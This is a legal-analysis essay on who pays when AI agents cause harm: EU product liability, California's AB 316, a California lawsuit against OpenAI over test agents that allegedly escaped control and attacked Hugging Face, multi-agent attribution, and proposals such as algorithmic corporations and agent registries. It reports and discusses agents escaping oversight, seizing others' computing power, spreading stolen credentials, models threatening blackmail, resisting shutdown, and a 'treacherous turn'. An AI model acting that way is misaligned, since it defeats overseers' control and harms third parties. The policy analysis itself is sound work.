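The new directive assigns liability quite well at both the deployment and model levels. The firm that sells the finished agent is the manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, if its model made the agent defective. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

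The directive would help in few of the cases discussed here. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover professional data or property used exclusively for work. If an agent wipes Julie's family photographs, she may have a claim. If it pays $200 to a fraudulent shoe shop, she has lost only money, so she must rely on her contract, her bank or ordinary negligence law. A company that loses $50,000 through a1 has no claim under the directive.

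A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so people harmed by an unreleased research model would have to seek compensation some other way.

### California removes one defence

California has dealt with the "chatbot did it" argument by statute. AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, courts had previously adapted old principles to software defects, but no statute explicitly covered AI autonomy as a defence.

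Under the provision published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly to blame.

AB 316 doesn't make anybody liable automatically. A victim suing for negligence still has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. If a hijacked a1 harms a third party, the deployer can't defend itself by saying that a1 decided to do it, but it can argue that it filtered web pages for hidden instructions as well as any competent firm would, or that most of the fault lies with the hijacker.

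Disputes over foreseeability may partly revive the old defence. A developer could accept that it is responsible for its AI in principle but argue that no reasonable firm could have predicted this particular behaviour. Blycha and colleagues think this should usually fail. They argue that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and that published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. On this view, a deployer knowingly accepts the risk that its agent will behave unpredictably. This seems right for break-ins and unauthorised payments, which are now familiar, but less so for new kinds of harm.

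### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by the California Attorney General's Office names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with up to 100 others whom the state has yet to identify. The state still has to prove all of its allegations.

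California claims in its suit that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state further alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

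The state's lawyers write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, because calling the agents rogue could make the attack look like an accident that nobody could have prevented. California wants the court to see it as the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to run models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment. The complaint also uses the models' unpredictability against OpenAI, alleging that the company was well aware of it. Attorney General Rob Bonta made the same point about responsibility at a press conference, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

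AB 316 may not apply here, although it seems to support this position, since OpenAI both developed and used the models. The statute concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face. The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and nuisance laws, not AB 316.

California writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alarm came first, and OpenAI then warned Hugging Face. The difference may matter less than it seems, because in both accounts OpenAI noticed nothing for days after the attack had ended.

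California is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. These remedies address both future and past harm, but they would not necessarily cover what Hugging Face spent on its response. The company might have to bring its own claim to recover that money.

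Even when everyone agrees on who should pay, the penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. The two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the court counted the 80 incidents, and $3.5 million if it counted the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. California courts have sometimes counted the people a company misled, which could produce a far larger penalty.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models. The company cites its technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards. It also says it has worked constructively with the Attorney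 General, but California disputes this too. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The fact that other labs have the same problem is a weak defence to a claim of careless testing, although it could help OpenAI show what precautions were normal in the industry. The new safeguards may matter more, because a court asked to abate a nuisance will want to know how much of it remains. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

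### What if nobody can tell whose agent did it?

To decide who pays, a court needs to choose between persons, and there are often far fewer persons than instances. California doesn't have to work out which of the 700 agents did what, since all belonged to one company. The same is partly true of the second fraudulent payment in the invented example, where four instances held the token but three of them worked for the same customer.

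The problem becomes serious when the agents that might have caused the harm belong to different firms. In another invented example, a retailer's coordinating agent splits a stock check between agents run by two other firms, B and C. One of these agents deletes a supplier's order records, which cost $90,000 to restore. Both used the same credential, so the supplier can't tell from its log which one deleted the records.

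American courts have a rule for cases much like this, called *alternative liability*. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters both carelessly fired towards a third man, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, making each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it.

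If B and C had each carelessly given their agents permission to delete records, the rule would fit well. Each firm would owe the supplier the full $90,000 unless it could clear itself, though the supplier could collect that sum only once. The rule might work even better for agents than for hunters, because B and C can keep logs, while a hunter has no record of where each pellet went. A firm that expects to bear the burden of proof also has a strong reason to keep good logs.

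However, alternative liability requires that every defendant was careless. C was not careless if its agent acted on a sensible instruction with permissions that any competent firm would have allowed, even though the agent may have caused the harm. Similarly, if instance x received a stolen token and its customer had no reason to know, the customer was not negligent, even though holding the token makes x a suspect.

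The rule also works only if the real culprit is among the defendants, which is unlikely when there are hundreds of candidates. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't tell which had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court thought it unfair to apply the hunters' rule to a handful of them, so it created *market-share liability*. If a plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the dose in question.

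This was reasonable for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous. A company with 20% of the market had probably caused about 20% of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm it had done. AI agents are much less uniform. Suppose three vendors handle all tasks of a certain kind, one task causes a loss of $280,000, and nobody recorded which vendor's agent did it.

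| Vendor | Share of tasks | Harmful errors per million tasks | Payment by market share | Payment by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 1 | $196,000 | $70,000 |
| E | 20% | 10 | $56,000 | $200,000 |
| F | 10% | 1 | $28,000 | $10,000 |

The last column multiplies each vendor's market share by its error rate. E probably caused the harm, but dividing the loss by market share makes the relatively safe D pay most of it. Using error rates would be fairer, but someone would have to measure them, and the experiments on instructions and teams suggest that they vary a lot with the set-up. The DES rule was tolerable because unfair payments averaged out over many cases. After a single incident, two of these vendors will pay for something they didn't do, and later cases may never make up for it.

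Market-share liability would be more defensible if many vendors ran the same version of an open-weight model with the same dangerous flaw and similar settings, because their agents would then resemble the pills. But victims would usually know who had developed the model, and might do better to sue the developer. The vendors would also have to disclose how many tasks they ran, though these are much easier to count than sales of a drug from decades earlier.

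Under the EU directive, if the victim can't identify any responsible firm established in the EU, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A marketplace for agents might face a similar rule, but it would help only if the victim knew which product caused the harm.

### Does liability law assume a single agent?

Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that multi-agent systems cause trouble for three established legal doctrines. The usual picture has one developer, one deployer and one user. In a multi-agent system, a coordinating agent may hand work to agents from companies that no human chose, and harm may come from how the agents interact.

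Product liability rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, and an employer's liability for its staff assumes that a principal authorised somebody to act. Here, software picks the next agent while the task is running. Rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but the victim would have to show what each agent contributed, and most systems don't record what passes between agents. Srinivasan adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence.

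Her last point seems mistaken. The statute applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so each company cannot use the defence for its own system. Her point about authority is also weaker than it looks. No human at the retailer chose B or C, but somebody there decided to let software choose, and a principal can authorise a person to delegate without approving each delegate. Her strongest point is the lack of records, which neither of these replies addresses.

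Contracts can fill some of the gap. The retailer can refuse to deal with any agent unless its operator agrees to keep logs, carry insurance and cover losses that the agent causes. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* comes from a joint project with UNCITRAL to write terms of this kind, because legislation will probably take time. A marketplace could put such terms in its rules, so that every operator accepts them on joining. They would then apply even if the coordinating agent selects its partners seconds before the work starts.

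The supplier that lost its records has no agreement with B or C, so a contract between those firms can't take away its rights, and it needs joint liability. If both firms' carelessness contributed to one loss, California law generally lets the victim collect all of its economic damages from either. If a court finds B 70% at fault and C 30%, the supplier can still recover the full $90,000 from C, which then has to pursue B for $63,000. The supplier has to prove that each firm was careless and contributed to the loss, but not exactly how much each agent did. If B is insolvent or out of reach, C bears the whole loss, which is hard on C but better than leaving it with the supplier.

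This combination fails when every firm acted reasonably. Suppose B's agent renames old records, as its instructions require, and C's agent deletes any record whose name it doesn't recognise. Together the two routines destroy the supplier's data, though each is harmless alone. Alternative liability doesn't apply because both agents caused the loss, and joint liability applies only if somebody was careless. The retailer is the best candidate for liability because it let its agent combine the two routines without testing the result, but a court might find that nobody could have been expected to do more.

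Legislators could close this gap with *strict liability*, which requires no proof of carelessness. Blycha and colleagues describe its use against whoever deploys an agent, or coordinates a swarm of them, as an open legal question. They warn that firms would avoid using agents if they could not practically manage or insure the risk. Srinivasan suggests several possible rules for dividing the loss, including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, and also suggests requiring logs at every handover.

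The presumption would fit better on the firm that deploys the coordinating agent. A developer may sell the same coordinating software to thousands of firms without knowing which outside agents each of them allows. The retailer can restrict its agent to approved partners, demand their logs and buy insurance for the job. It would need that insurance before the agent starts work, since a small retailer could easily be unable to pay $90,000 afterwards.

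## Should the law treat the AI agent itself as a unit?

Even strict liability does little if the person liable has no money, lives outside the court's jurisdiction or can't be found. Arbel and colleagues therefore want courts to be able to penalise AI agents too, by taking away money and permissions that the agents rely on. This would require a new kind of legal entity, because AI agents can't currently own anything. Critics suspect that such an entity would mainly help people avoid paying damages.

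### When human liability runs out

A principal may be dead, bankrupt, abroad or hidden behind false accounts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that many autonomous agents will work in the economy with no responsible person behind them, in which case the search for a human owner "may prove futile".

Arbel and colleagues think that human liability can also fail when the principal is solvent and easy to find. Somebody who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading leaves it to choose the venue, draw up the guest list and resolve clashing dates, because the point of using an agent is to avoid those decisions. The agent's goals depend on its training, the deployer's instructions, the user's request and what it encounters during the task, and no one person knows all of this. Checking every step would take the user so long that the agent would save no work. So if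 an agent commits a fraud that its careful user could not reasonably have prevented, making the user pay will not prevent further frauds of that kind.

A user who can't control an agent can still decide how much money to trust it with, and will probably choose a lower limit if they have to cover losses from its frauds. Developers have even more influence. An employer can't simply remove an employee's dishonest habit, but Anthropic said it had stopped its newer models from threatening blackmail. Penalising the developer may therefore change agents' behaviour more directly than penalising the agents. The stronger argument for acting against agents is that the responsible humans sometimes can't be found or can't pay.

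### The case for leaving it with people

The law professor Jack Balkin wrote in 2015, in a passage that Arbel and colleagues quote, that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI does good or harm. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, went further in 2018 and called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least.

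Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), warn that courts may end up treating software as a person if they rely too heavily on the idea that it acts for a human. They regard Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot as a predictable result of this thinking, and want the companies behind AI agents to stay responsible for their products. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, the legal scholar Lior also rejects electronic personhood and would hold the developer or maker accountable.

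Waltermann (2021) argues in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that law is a human invention and can treat something as responsible whatever philosophers decide about its agency. She is replying to the objection that software can't be responsible because it can't really act. She adds that a court could hold an AI and its owner responsible together, so that the owner could not use the AI to avoid responsibility. This seems right conceptually, but whether owners avoid liability in practice depends on who has to pay when the AI's money runs out.

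### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. One or more people form the company and put their names on record as its owners. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when the new owner is on the public record, as with land.
2. The company receives a unique number. It can now own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
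3. The owners choose an AI manager, which receives the company's private key. Any AI that holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager gives other AIs tokens with narrower powers. For example, one copy may inspect a home network's settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
5. A bank or shop that deals with one of these AIs checks its signature against a national register of companies' public keys. The register may also show the limits of that AI's authority, for instance that it can make deals worth up to $10,000 until a certain date.

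The company has legally acted if and only if there is a valid signature. If there is one, the company can't object that a subagent went beyond its instructions, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate party.

Suppose the customer in the invented example had run its 20 instances through such a company. Investigators couldn't tell from the token which of four instances had made the second fraudulent payment. Under these rules they wouldn't need to, because the payment would count as the company's own act, even if it was made by x, which runs for a different customer. The rule makes attribution easy, but it would leave people whose tokens a thief has copied worse off than today, when they can often recover such payments. Legislators would probably want an exception for stolen tokens, and investigators would then have to find out who had used them.

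The owners would normally lose no more than they had put in. Courts could make them pay more if they underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own, used it to hide fraud or ordered the harm themselves. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because people are more likely to put their agents in a company that protects them. They would accept stricter rules if experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily.

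Even with this inducement, they doubt that enough people would volunteer. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer would rather deal with an anonymous agent. They want the law eventually to require such a company for any AI agent that takes significant actions in public, and to make businesses check an agent's credentials. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Shops would see the company's credentials but not necessarily the owner's name, much as a card payment identifies the customer to the bank but not always to the shop.

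### Would scarce resources make it act as one agent?

Recording the owners would provide thin identity, the link to a responsible human. Thick identity, a lasting unit with coherent goals, is harder to establish. Arbel and colleagues expect it to develop by itself, without officials studying the AIs' goals, because the company would hold the money and computing power that its agents depend on.

They imagine one Claude instance that holds the key to the company's money and has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another that has to book one to Copenhagen. If the first gives the second full powers, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and no court will return it. The first therefore has an incentive to offer something safer, such as permission to look up the price of a car to the airport. The second may accept because it can't book anything without the company's money. If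 it proves reliable, the first can give it wider powers later.

Some managers will misjudge, but selection is supposed to weed out their companies. If two rival AIs had full powers, each would hurry to spend the company's money before the other did, and the company would soon be unable to pay for the computing power it runs on. The surviving companies should be those whose most powerful AIs share goals, so a fine would set back the same AIs that could have prevented the harm.

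Agents' need for computing power gives a court leverage only if they can't get that power elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over machines that other people were paying for. An agent that can steal what it needs depends less on a company's bank balance. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research by Anthropic on whether models can copy themselves without access to a data centre, and expect that models may soon be able to do so.

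An agent also needs something to lose, but the company ultimately belongs to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that owners whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the money out and close the company. They suggest that the owners of a successful company might instead pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its money on their own goals. Without that, a fine matters only to an agent that needs the money for its task. A fine might well restrain an agent that expects to manage the same warehouse for years, but it would do little to restrain one that has to win a contract by Friday if the court won't rule until next year.

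Nor can the company lose more than it has. Let *G* be what a fraud is worth to the agents running the company, *p* the chance that a court catches it, and *A* the company's other assets. If the agents have already spent the proceeds, the expected penalty is at most *p* × *A*, so the fraud pays whenever:

G > p × A

If *p* is 50% and the company has $10,000, any fraud worth more than $5,000 is profitable. To deter a fraud worth $50,000, the company would need at least $100,000. Legislators could require a minimum amount of capital. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but the agents would have even less at stake unless the insurer watched them closely.

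The manager also has to judge which other agents share its goals. Arbel and colleagues suppose that an instance could work out its own goals and infer that an exact copy has the same ones. But GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from run to run on the startup founder's laptop, and in Hao and Ho's experiment a little training changed which copies a model counted as itself. The Hugging Face attackers also posted credentials where hundreds of other agents could use them, but that is weak evidence against the theory because the credentials belonged to other people and the agents lost nothing if somebody misused them.

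Selection is the least convincing part. It removes companies that run out of money, which are not necessarily the ones that do harm. A company whose AIs all agree on a profitable fraud and hide it well may outlast an honest competitor. Owners can also rescue a badly run company with more money. And because selection works through failures, it is a poor way to find out which AI managers are too dangerous to run something like a power station.

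There is little direct evidence either way. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports the claim that models can take a stated penalty into account, but not that groups of them would organise themselves into coherent companies. Human companies face much the same pressures, yet some have departments that stay in conflict for decades.

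### What a freeze would take hold of

A court could freeze the company's bank account, as with any company, but cancelling its master key would often work better. If the keeper of the register cancelled the key, every token that depended on it should stop working at every firm that checked the register. At present, somebody has to contact each firm that accepts the agent's credentials. Officials could also withdraw a licence the company needs, or order hosting companies to stop selling it computing power.

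In the invented example, cancelling the master key would cut off all 20 of the customer's instances from the company's money. It would also cut off x, which was using one of the company's tokens. Cancelling only a1's token would leave 17 of the customer's instances unaffected.

Neither measure switches an instance off. An instance on its owner's computer could keep running and using any money or passwords it had outside the company. If the fault was in the model's weights, the other 999 customers would also remain at risk, because their companies would have different keys.

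Putting agents in a company might also affect how they react to being shut down. If an operator stops one instance, the company keeps its property and contracts, so an agent that mainly pursues the company's goals has less reason to resist. Arbel and colleagues concede that this wouldn't help with an instance that cares about its own survival.

### Anthropomorphism, patience and loss of control

Penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and frustration, and AI agents may feel neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't depend on feelings. They define an agent's goals as the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, and point out that even *E. coli* change course as nearby nutrients and toxins change. This is a good answer to the objection that they treat software as human, but it doesn't show that agents respond steadily enough for a distant fine to matter.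 When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, more than half of the reminder's effect was gone within three turns.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough not to, which AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*. Running a company would let such an AI build up money lawfully while it waited. Arbel and colleagues answer that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that officials can at least see and confiscate what a registered company owns. They add that a lawful route to its goals makes rebelling less attractive, and that other AI-run companies that profit from trade would have reasons to help stop a rebellion.

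These are reasons to expect fewer AIs to go rogue, but they offer little protection against one that can already ignore a court. The other companies may not help if they run on the same model and share its goals. Arbel and colleagues mention that governments could address this by requiring variety in how developers train models.

AIs that obey every law could still end up controlling much of the economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a June 2026 post by the A-corp's inventors on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, responds that AI agents are entering these systems anyway and would be safer with registered names and credentials that officials could revoke. Their longer article adds that the profits of automation might otherwise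 go to a few AI firms, whereas governments could tax AI-run companies and share out the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors.

These remedies need governments that the companies haven't captured, and a wealthy company can pay for a lot of lobbying. Human owners' control is also in tension with the incentives meant to restrain the AIs. The owners keep control because they can take the company's money away, but the more freely they can do that, the less the AIs have to lose.

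### Registering agents as objects

Courts can act against a thing without treating it as a person. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners knew nothing about the attacks. The owners got back only their cargo.

Blycha and colleagues also propose treating AI systems as *legal objects*, under a scheme they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons (people or companies). Each system would also have legal terms in a form that software can apply. As the agent worked, software would check its acts against those terms and the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. A "legal kill switch" would end the agent's authority to act. The scheme also covers benefits, because it is often unclear who owns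 the data and other valuable things an agent produces.

Their definition of an AI agent includes agents that another agent has created, even as copies of itself, and systems of several agents acting together. A swarm could therefore be registered as a single collection. One entry covering all 20 of the customer's instances, including forks and subagents, would be enough to show who answers for them. But cancelling that entry would stop all 20. Separate entries would allow a narrower freeze, but would mean registering instances that may last only a few minutes. The best arrangement is probably one entry for the collection, with a lineage record that shows which instance did what.

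Unlike the algorithmic corporation, this scheme leaves liability with existing people and companies and gives them no new protection from it, which addresses much of Desai and Riedl's concern. But it doesn't help the victim of a bankrupt principal unless registration also requires insurance. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is limited by participants who remain outside it, and warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. They also leave open who should govern the registry. Turning law into terms that software can apply may be just as hard, because judges still argue about standards such as reasonable care, which are harder to program than a $500 limit.

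### Duties without rights

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) proposes giving AI agents duties but no rights. He and his co-authors want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. They call the agents they hope to avoid "AI henchmen" (quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The law currently puts duties only on persons, so an AI agent has no more legal duty to obey it than a cow does. O'Keefe would therefore make AI agents *legal actors*, on which the law imposes duties whether or not it ever lets them own property or sue.

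A simpler option is to say that an AI has broken the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach and sees its appeal, since people can already discuss whether the King of England has acted lawfully even though he may be immune from prosecution. But the comparison will get harder as agents do things that no human can, such as erasing their own memories or delegating work to copies of themselves. It also fails for laws that apply only to AIs. If a statute banned agents from copying themselves without permission, no human could break it, so there would be no human violation to use as a comparison.

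Giving the agent legal duties could also change who pays. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has done something wrong, so courts could hold the customer liable as a1's employer only if they could find that a1 had broken a duty. The agent would still have no money, so its duty could affect events only through its training and the people who are liable for it.

O'Keefe notes that courts may need rules on when several instances count as one actor, but he doesn't propose any. Such rules matter little for compensation when every instance that might have caused the harm was acting for the same customer. They matter more if a court forbids "the agent" to do something again, since someone has to know whether the order also covers later copies.

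| | Algorithmic corporation | Registered legal object | Legal actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The company | The responsible person | The AI agent |
| Whose money pays | The company's, and sometimes the owners' | The responsible person's | The principal's, if the law makes the principal liable |
| What a freeze can act on | Keys, money, computing contracts and licences | The agent's registered authority | Nothing that the agent owns; someone has to stop the deployment |
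| How copies count | As one, if they act under the same company's key | Separately or as a collection | Courts would have to decide |

### What governments have done

Legislators have mostly refused to give AI systems legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but in October 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

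These laws would probably not stop people from owning a company that AIs run, because the company would be the legal person. They also don't clearly rule out giving AIs duties without rights. Company law may be a bigger obstacle to the A-corp, since Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee are more flexible and recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which software can govern. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further than the personhood bans and stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

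In Argentina, by contrast, President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a new category of company for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill would replace a companies law from 1972 and also recognise DAOs. Under the bill, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, each automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its own assets for harm its AI agents caused.

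On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the A-corp's inventors welcome the rule on paying for harm but argue that victims could not use it, because the bill leaves out registries, keys and disclosure of owners. They may be slightly unfair about registries. The lawyer Débora Cohen, a former head of Argentina's Inspección General de Justicia, told a hearing on 11 August that the bill would create a national register of companies. According to the Senate's account, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), she also warned that the register would expose companies in different provinces with the same name, and that the bill didn't explain how to deal with them. Even with distinct names, victims would still need something like a register of keys to connect a payment to a company.

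Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill in the Senate in June, saying he saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). At the August hearing, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the old law needed changing but said that this bill served only to limit business owners' liability.

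The government gave way later that month, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The bill was still in committee, and on 28 September iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) still described the proposal as one that would give AI systems legal standing without human intervention. The promised change may also achieve less than it seems to, because Bullrich spoke of "physical" persons but also of a management body with at least one *legal* person competent to control the systems, and a legal person can be a company. If the final law allows that, investigators could find that the only person responsible for an automated company is another company.
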